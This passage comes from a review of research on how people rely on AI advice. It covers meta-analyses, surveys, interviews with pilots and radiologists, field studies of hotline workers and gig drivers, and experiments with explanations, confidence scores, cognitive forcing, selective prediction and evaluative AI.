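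The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Claude agreed with the other agents on 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose extracted data it rechecked. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. But the main finding closely matches the 2024 result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies that people had read. This makes it less likely that extraction errors produced the finding.

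### Explanations when people learn the outcomes

One objection to the 2024 analysis is that most participants had no chance to learn how good the AI was. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in that analysis and found that only ten included experiments that told participants the correct answers as they worked. The effects below again compare people working with AI against either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better.

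| Experiments | Number of effects | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations were associated with clear losses when participants received no feedback on outcomes, and with apparent gains when they did. The two groups differed by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

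This is plausible, because a loan officer who sees which recommendations turn out badly could learn that the model errs whenever it puts a lot of weight on a new job.

The evidence is thin, though, because the 24 effects with both explanations and feedback come from only four papers, and the interval for them includes zero. In one of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, participants did about as well with a confidence score and no explanation, so that paper's good results can't be due to pairing explanations with feedback.

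The two papers' counts also differ, and the difference is unexplained. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis took its coding of explanations from Vaccaro and colleagues' data, but it has 172 effects from experiments with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues' table has 142.

None of the ten papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the apparent effect of feedback may be due to some other difference between the studies. Berger and colleagues checked the moderators from the 2024 analysis one at a time and found that the direction of the result did not change, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Ahn and colleagues varied it in their speed-dating experiments, and feedback improved predictions only slightly.

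### What pooled accuracy leaves out

The meta-analyses are limited by what the original experiments measured. Berger and colleagues found that every effect in the 2024 analysis came from an artificial setting, in a laboratory or online, where participants had only one task. The median number of trials was 30, and about nine-tenths of the effects came from studies with a single session. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how a radiologist would use a system in her second year with it. Haag also excluded numerical estimates, such as apartment prices, and experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, a design that many of the medical experiments used.

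Most of these studies use accuracy as the outcome, which can stay the same while people become less selective, as happened in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. An average of 0.09 could therefore reflect better judgement in some experiments and mere compliance in others.

Few studies measure selectivity directly. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and found only 22 papers that did so with objective measures. They excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. An intervention improved appropriate reliance in seven of the 22 papers, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Not all the interventions were explanations, and a paper could count in more than one group, but these results do not suggest a dependable benefit.

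Even a meta-analysis of selective reliance would need experiments that compare the effects of uncertainty and opacity. The most useful design would give one group the AI's advice alone, a second the advice with a tested confidence score, a third the advice with an explanation, and a fourth the advice with both. Researchers would then report how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran a similar experiment in 2020, but only nine people saw their explanation.

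## Interviews, surveys and observation at work

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers set up. At work, a pilot or radiologist also has colleagues to ask, other sources of information and too little time. Surveys and interviews record what people say they want from AI, and a few researchers have watched professionals use it or examined records of their decisions.

### Surveys of trust in opaque models

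*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) reports a survey of 320 people on Mechanical Turk, who rated their trust in different ways of using AI. Each person read two descriptions, one of a service that plans meals and one of a court that sets a prison sentence. The researchers also varied six other features, including whether the model was readable and whether its confidence was available.

| Feature | Average trust (out of 4) | Average trust (out of 4) |
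|---|---|---|
| Decision | Meal plan: 2.4 | Prison sentence: 2.0 |
| Model | Readable: 2.4 | Black box: 2.1 |
| Facts about its training and testing | Available: 2.4 | Withheld: 2.0 |
| Its confidence in the recommendation | Available: 2.3 | Withheld: 2.2 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. People distrusted black boxes and distrusted AI in sentencing, but opacity did not lower trust significantly more for prison sentences than for meals. One participant did think opacity mattered more in sentencing, because being assigned a taco without a reason is not nearly as bad as being sentenced to life in prison without one.

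Confidence information raised ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the AI decided alone, but made almost no difference when a judge or chef made the final decision. This may be weaker evidence against Zhang and Hußmann's view than it seems, because the respondents were judging the arrangement from outside. They had no recommendation to accept or reject, and so no use for a confidence score.

The wording of the descriptions may also have lowered trust in the black box. They stated outright that nobody could find out why the model had made its decision, or that facts about its training would not be available. One respondent suspected that the developers were hiding something, so some of the distrust may have been a reaction to secrecy.

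A newer survey asked people about AI they had used themselves. For *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) had 342 people in South Korea, most of them aged 30 or younger, choose one system and rate it. They rated how well it explained itself, how accurate it was, how well they understood it, and how much they trusted and relied on it. Rehman then estimated how strongly each rating went with the next in a chain from explanation to understanding, trust, a feeling of knowing when to trust the system, and finally reliance. Multiplying the links gives

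0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600 = 0.051

so people who rated a system's explanations one standard deviation higher would report only 0.05 standard deviations more reliance through this chain. The same calculation for perceived accuracy, which leads directly to trust, gives 0.19.

The simple correlations with reported reliance are closer together, at 0.32 for perceived accuracy, 0.29 for perceived transparency and 0.22 for perceived explainability. Accuracy has a large lead in the chain partly because Rehman assumes that explanations affect reliance only through understanding and trust.

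All these figures compare one opinion with another. Rehman did not test whether participants understood their system, or record which system they had in mind, so many may have been rating a chatbot or a film recommender. People who trusted their system more were also more likely to believe that their trust matched its performance. As Rehman notes, people who trust a system too much could believe this too.

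### Why preferences do not identify the cause of mistakes

People can report what makes them uneasy about AI advice, but overreliance tends to happen when nothing makes them uneasy. Suppose a model gives a loan officer ten wrong recommendations in a year. She catches two because the reasons given are odd, and accepts the other eight because they look sensible. If a survey asks what would help her, she will probably think of the two she caught and ask for clearer reasons. She cannot describe what misled her in the other eight, because she does not know they were wrong.

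Experiments have found similar gaps between opinion and behaviour. In one, general practitioners trusted highlighted text most but were no more accurate with it.

Preferences are better evidence about whether people will use a system at all. In *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues cite a sales team that abandoned a machine-learning project because they could not interpret the model, even though it performed well. Experiments that hand people the advice cannot detect this kind of rejection.

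### Pilots and the AI in the cockpit

Interviews let people say which problems matter to them. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four pilots for about an hour and a half each. Three were test pilots with a background in fighter aircraft. The pilots worried most that AI would fail in complex or unusual situations. Procedures cover most situations, but a captain sometimes has to depart from them, and the pilots doubted that a machine could detect when. One had tried a research prototype that could not plan ahead, and said he would have thrown a co-pilot like that off the flight deck.

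They also feared what aviation researchers call clumsy automation, which saves the crew work when there is little to do but adds work when they are busy. An assistant that wrongly assesses the situation might issue alerts that the crew has to dismiss during an emergency.

Today's instruments seem to spare pilots this kind of effort. One pilot said he checks whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green range, and it makes no difference to him whether it is 260 or 280 bar. Like the driver with the brakes, he relies on the system without following its workings in detail, and he uses the display to judge when to look more closely. The interviewees reported no difficulty in monitoring such systems, but Zhang and colleagues treat that answer with caution because decades of research on automation bias have found otherwise.

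In his thesis, Zhang concludes from these interviews that the black box is not pilots' primary concern. The transcripts support this, but they also show that opacity mattered to the pilots. Trust came up less often than the other worries, but when it did, the pilots' most important request was for the system to explain its advice, especially when the advice went against their own expectations. One described hearing the reason and then deciding either that the system was right or that he would do it his own way. Another was concerned with reliability. He could find out how good a young co-pilot was by talking to them, and he asked how an AI could tell him how good it was.

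### Eight pilots who refused to check every recommendation

The 2023 study looked at the choice of another airport when a flight cannot continue to its destination. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover. The landing gear did not fully retract after take-off, which increased fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

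The researchers showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups of an assistant for a flight on which a passenger has a heart attack. One ranked the surrounding airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other flagged concerns throughout the flight, such as heavy rain expected at the time of arrival, but did not rank the airports. The researchers then asked what the pilots would do if the system's best airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no data on.

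The pilots disliked the idea of having to look out for such gaps. One asked whether he would have to do that every time. Another said he would not use such a system because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. Seven of the eight said they would use the system only if they could rely on it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues described the same weighing of effort in their maze experiments. It is a problem for confidence scores as well as explanations, because both leave the pilot to decide during an emergency whether to trust the machine's output. A score might take less time to read than an explanation.

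Yet six of the eight pilots said they would double-check the system, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by saying that pilots want to fit the system into their own reasoning, as they would use a co-pilot who points out something they had missed. But the pilots may have been describing how a careful pilot should behave rather than how they would. When Zhang later put pilots in a flight simulator, those who received recommendations were more likely to choose an airport whose heavy traffic the AI had overlooked.

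Five pilots stressed the importance of transparency, but none asked how the system would work. They wanted to know what counted for or against an airport. One wanted to know whether the data were new or half a day old, and another wanted a link from each suggestion to the raw data behind it. Pilots can use information like this to check a suggestion, and Fok and Weld recommend explanations that make such checks possible.

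Interviews with so few people can show that a concern exists and how pilots reason about it, but not reliably how common it is. Even if the eight had been a random sample, finding that none of them asked how the system worked would be compatible with about three in ten pilots wanting to know. Something true of seven of the eight could be true of anywhere from about half of all pilots to nearly all of them. But all eight were from Germany's aviation industry, and Zhang and colleagues note that working culture differs between regions.

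The pilots also watched demonstrations and could not try either mock-up, so their opinions might change after a week of use. Five preferred the ranking, although five also praised the chance to plan ahead during normal flight, which the researchers had built only into the other mock-up. Four said they noticed little difference in what the two did.

### Radiologists with no reasons for a disagreement

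The pilot imagined wanting a reason if the system contradicted him, and radiologists already face such contradictions. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI to diagnose lung cancer, another to diagnose breast cancer and the third to judge the age of children's bones.

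In all three departments, the tool's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. They could not discuss the disagreement as they could with a colleague, who can point to a shadow on the scan.

The lung radiologists dealt with this by working to relate the tool's findings to their own, and they regularly took its results into account in their final judgement. Radiologists in the other two departments did not develop these habits, and the AI contributed little to their considered judgements.

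This study of radiologists is the best field evidence that opacity matters. They were experts working with real patients, and their trouble began when the AI gave a conflicting result without reasons. The study supports Senoner and colleagues' view that opacity causes some of the uncertainty about outputs.

The study does not show that explanations would have solved the problem. The lung radiologists used AI advice thoughtfully even though their tool was opaque, so opacity alone does not prevent this. The departments differed in their images, diseases and tools as well as their habits, so we cannot tell why one succeeded. The researchers observed how radiologists reached their judgements, which does not establish whose diagnoses were more accurate.

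The radiologists also faced output uncertainty, because they had to decide which of two conflicting judgements was correct. Knowing how often the tool had been right in similar past disagreements would have given them some basis for deciding, even without its reasons. Letting doctors test the tool could also help. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pathologists could adjust how a system searched for similar medical images. They used the controls to work out whether a surprising result was the algorithm's error or their own oversight.

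### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives them a risk score based on the county's records. For part of the time the model was in use, a technical fault made some of its inputs wrong, so some families received the wrong score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores the workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the model, so they were not simply ignoring it.

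The workers did not need an explanation of the model to do this. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the records showed repeated earlier reports but the score was low, a worker had reason to doubt the score.

Most participants in the experiments saw the same census entry or biography as the AI, so they had no information that it lacked. The result suggests that those experiments may underestimate people who do have such information.

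However, the fault may have produced errors that were unusually easy to catch, because the workers could see the correct data while the model was using wrong data. When a model makes a wrong prediction from correct data, the records contain no such contradiction. A score also counted as wrong here only if it differed from the one the model would have produced without the fault, and that score could itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

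The fault gave the researchers a standard for judging the overrides, which an ordinary override log lacks. The user in the first worked example rejected 14 of 100 outputs, so a log would show an override rate of 14%. It would not show that only six of those rejections corrected an error and the other eight introduced one. It would also miss the 14 wrong outputs she accepted, because she did not override them.

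A worker may override a score without thinking it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that another study of child-maltreatment screening found a mismatch between what the model predicts and how decision makers think about a case. If a model estimates a family's long-term risk and the worker is asking whether the child is safe tonight, she can believe the score and still decide against it. To learn about appropriate reliance from override logs, an agency would have to record the reason for each override and follow up a sample of the cases in which workers agreed with the model.

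### Gig drivers and a week of estimates

Professionals also learn about a system from how its advice turns out. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied this among gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps and choose their own hours. A tool recommended when drivers should work and estimated their earnings. Of the 51 drivers who began the study, 33 completed seven days with the tool.

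The estimates were averages of what drivers had earned in the same city at the same hour, and the researchers chose not to emphasise that the tool used AI. The study is therefore more about advice with uncertain results than about AI in particular. Unlike most experiments, it concerned decisions that affected people's income.

Drivers saw the estimates in one of four forms. The first gave a single figure for the week, and the second gave a figure for each day. The third gave a range from a bad week to a good one, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth gave the same range but worded it more cautiously, as what a driver following the schedule would earn on average.

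Before using the tool, drivers who saw the plain range trusted it more than those who saw a single weekly figure (4.18 against 3.34 out of 5). After a week, the difference had disappeared. Trust began at 3.37 among drivers who saw the cautious wording, so that wording seems to have cancelled the initial gain.

Experience with the estimates had a clearer effect on reliance. Drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool if they felt that the day's earnings had at least matched the estimate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to perceived accuracy, but by their measure, an estimate that was far too low would also be accurate, so the result may show only that drivers kept using a tool that had not disappointed them.

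Drivers who saw daily figures or the cautiously worded range relied on the tool significantly more than those who saw the single weekly figure, but they did not trust it more. The study counted drivers as no longer relying on the tool if they did not fill in the next day's survey, which is a weakness because some may have tired of the surveys rather than the advice.

Seven drivers gave interviews afterwards, and their comments show how differently people can read the same uncertainty. Three of the four who had seen ranges liked them but paid particular attention to the optimistic figure. One driver lost trust in the tool because he found it hard to believe that anyone could earn as little as the pessimistic figure. That figure came from earnings records, in which one in ten drivers had earned that amount or less.

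## Tests of other ways to bring AI into a decision

With explanations and confidence scores, users still have to judge a finished recommendation, which the pilots in the interviews did not want to do case by case. Designers can instead change when the AI contributes or what it contributes. If users' main difficulty is not knowing whether an output is correct, these changes may help more than explaining the output.

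### Thirty-two pilots and four versions of a tool

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for choosing a diversion airport, based on the two mock-ups from the 2023 interviews. Thirty-two professional pilots used the tool on a tablet beside a flight simulator, with eight pilots using each of its four versions. All four versions showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with their weather, runways, flight times and remaining fuel.

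- The version without AI showed the plain table, and only once the emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as the best. Yellow and red cells showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- The hints version also worked during normal flight, when coloured cells pointed out possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency the hints changed to suit it, but the tool never ranked the airports.
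- The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand. It combined so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell why an airport scored well, and in that respect it resembled an opaque model.

Each pilot flew three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London. The tool favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice that 30 of the 32 pilots made. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The tool favoured Casablanca, and all but one pilot chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The researchers had expected pilots to resist, because a focus group had preferred to stay in Europe, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

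In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. They counted choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic as overreliance.

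| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with recommendations alone than without AI (p = 0.02, in a one-sided test for an increase). The other differences could be chance, so the experiment does not establish that hints are safer than recommendations. Even if the two had the same effect, a gap at least this large in favour of hints would appear about 30% of the time.

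Pilots with hints chose Hanover more often than pilots without AI, possibly because the tool's colours misled them. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, the main alternative to Hanover. Many pilots thought the wet runways unimportant but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red was why he had looked at Hanover. Pilots without the colours dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them.

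Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with hints. After the engine failure, they decided 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than without AI, 99 seconds sooner with hints and 119 seconds sooner with both. The differences between the three AI versions could be due to chance. Pilots who saw only a recommendation tended to start from it and then had to check it, which took up the time the recommendation might have saved.

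In the heart-attack scenario, many pilots who had been following the hints already had Casablanca in mind. For those with the combined version, the recommendation confirmed their plan, and they decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). This preparation was less useful when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing and now had time to spare.

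The hints helped pilots form a plan to compare with a recommendation, but did not indicate whether the recommendation was correct. They did not measurably slow pilots down. The experiment shows little about underreliance, because in the first two scenarios nearly everyone made the choice that the tool favoured.

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the tool took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. This somewhat supports Zhang and Hußmann, although only half the pilots had seen recommendations to ask about. Each pilot also flew alone. Airliners normally have two pilots, and the second might have thought of the traffic.

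### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether cognitive forcing would make people examine AI advice more carefully.

The 199 participants, from Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained the replacements it suggested. Some participants saw this advice at once. Others saw it only after clicking a button, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

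| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong, and forcing did not significantly raise accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from

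(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

to

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

So people probably caught more of the wrong advice but also used less of the right advice. This is the expected result of a design that slows people down without giving them new information about the output.

Some of the people who saw the advice immediately also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. Showing the figure made no significant difference, which counts slightly against Zhang and Hußmann's view.

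Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Average trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and immediate advice, although people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). The researchers also found that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but trusting people may follow wrong advice more often whatever the design.

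Professionals may react differently from these lay participants. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing AI advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. For radiologists, forming a view first might mainly increase underreliance.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments on the timing of advice. Lay people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right in 92.5% of cases.

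In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice automatically for half of the pairs and only on request for the other half. They requested it for 27% of the pairs in the second half. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Not asking helped people when the AI was wrong but deprived them of useful advice when it was right. Those who did ask followed the advice more than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure, which is also when they tend to be least able to check the advice.

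In another experiment, 86 people gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed, and could then change theirs. On other pairs, the same people saw the AI's advice immediately or not at all. The table converts the reported percentages into errors per 1,000 decisions.

| | Advice at once | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 56 | 40 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 21 | 28 |
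| All errors | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. The AI alone would have made 75 errors. When the AI was wrong, people made more errors if they saw its advice only after disagreeing with it. In 19 of those 28 cases, the person had initially made the same mistake as the AI, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but may increase underreliance. In this experiment, however, people rejected less of the correct advice when they saw it only after a disagreement.

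People could use disagreement with the AI as a clue to whether its output was correct. Based on the reported figures, when the person and the AI agreed, their shared answer was right about 98% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI was right only 64% of the time. People also used their second look well, switching to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong.

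In Chen, Luo and Sra's experiment on meals for people with diabetes, participants switched answers about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. The faces may have been easier to judge than the meals, because people could look at them again for a difference they had missed. Asking people for a first answer reduced output uncertainty without making the model less opaque, and it required a second decision in only about 15% of cases. It cannot help when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

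### Withholding advice when confidence is low

With selective advice, the system shows its output only when the model's confidence is above a set threshold. In a related method, learning to defer, the model either decides a case or passes it to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes attempts to base such choices on whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right.

Selective advice should reduce output uncertainty, because the outputs people still see are more reliable. But this works only if the model's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, and it often doesn't. People also have to decide the cases where the model gives no advice as well as they would have without any AI.

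*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding some of a model's predictions from clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers used the known answers to choose which predictions to withhold, so that a poor confidence score would not affect the results. Of the model's 135 predictions, they chose 28 with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%. Withholding the 28 raised the accuracy of the advice on display from about 74% to 91%, which is probably better than a real system could manage.

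Selective advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it led clinicians to miss more illness (false negatives). *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians who knew a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did with no model. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean there was nothing to find, when it meant only that the model was unreliable on that case.

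Selective advice thus adds little time but can replace one kind of error with another. A missed pneumonia may be worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so a hospital would need to count the two errors separately. *OmniMed-Jev* reports that models rarely abstain when abstaining matters clinically, so a system might still display some of its most dangerous mistakes.

Showing doubtful advice has a drawback too, because it can stop people from admitting that they don't know. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to decline to answer and lowered their accuracy by about 18 points. Higher stakes did not significantly change either effect.

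### Evidence for and against several answers

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that AI should help people weigh several possible answers instead of recommending one and justifying it. He calls this approach evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, gives the example of a system that helps a doctor assess a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions, then shows the evidence for and against the few plausible ones, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. Miller accepts that recommendations may still work best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

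Le and colleagues built a version of this idea for house prices. Their system calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each of three price ranges (low, medium and high). For the high range, the formula is

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | high price) / P(feature | not high price)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 15% of the others. Good construction is four times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 4, or 1.39. If 30% of high-priced houses lack a fireplace, compared with 60% of the others, the weight for lacking one is log 0.5, or −0.69. The weights add up to 0.69, which is log 2, so the two features together double the odds of a high price. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the chance rises from 33% to 50%. The calculation assumes that the features are independent, although well-built houses may be more likely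 to have fireplaces.

Lay people then judged house prices from six features. The first group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, the second saw only that evidence, and the third saw the evidence for all three price ranges without a prediction. The third group made better decisions than the other two. It overrelied on the AI less than the first group but underrelied slightly more, and it underrelied less than the second group.

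This result is promising for Miller's proposal. Seeing all three ranges can reduce output uncertainty, since similar totals for two of them show that the choice between them is close. But participants could still usually arrive at the AI's hidden prediction by picking the range with the highest total, because the three price ranges were equally common. Participants who saw all the evidence also drew on it more than on their own knowledge of houses. If the model's evidence is wrong, presenting it in pieces may not protect them.

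In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians chose treatments for patients using several kinds of AI information. For one patient, many were undecided between fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Every participant who saw that most other clinicians had not given vasopressors chose fluids. For another patient, one participant compared the predicted risks of two options and concluded that the AI was "suggesting" one of them. People can therefore treat information as a recommendation even when the system makes none.

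When the predicted outcomes showed no meaningful difference between two treatments, some clinicians recognised that neither was clearly better, which a single recommendation would have hidden. In other cases, clinicians ignored the predicted outcomes or adapted an AI plan to their own style of practice. These observations don't establish whether the information led to better treatment.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) develops a formal way to rank diagnoses by the arguments for and against them. The ranking is meant to show which diagnoses the evidence favours and leave the decision to the doctor. However, a doctor in a hurry might consider only the top diagnosis. In the urgent heart-attack scenario of the flight experiment, most pilots with the hints version considered only the first airport in the table, even though the tool had merely sorted the airports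 by flight time.

### Helping people find what they need

Some systems help with an earlier step of the decision. Zhang and colleagues describe one that directs pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without predicting whether they do. Its designers set it to flag even slightly suspicious areas. If a pathologist finds no tumour in any of them, she can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. False alarms take up her time, but she can examine each one, and the system rarely fails to flag a tumour, which is the error that would be hardest for her to catch.

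Another team redesigned a tool that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis. The new version suggests laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. Unlike an explanation of the risk score, a test result adds information about the patient, but testing takes time, which can be short in an emergency. Zhang notes that such systems are tailored to particular tasks and may be hard to apply elsewhere. Zhang also notes that it is unclear how well they work compared with recommendations.
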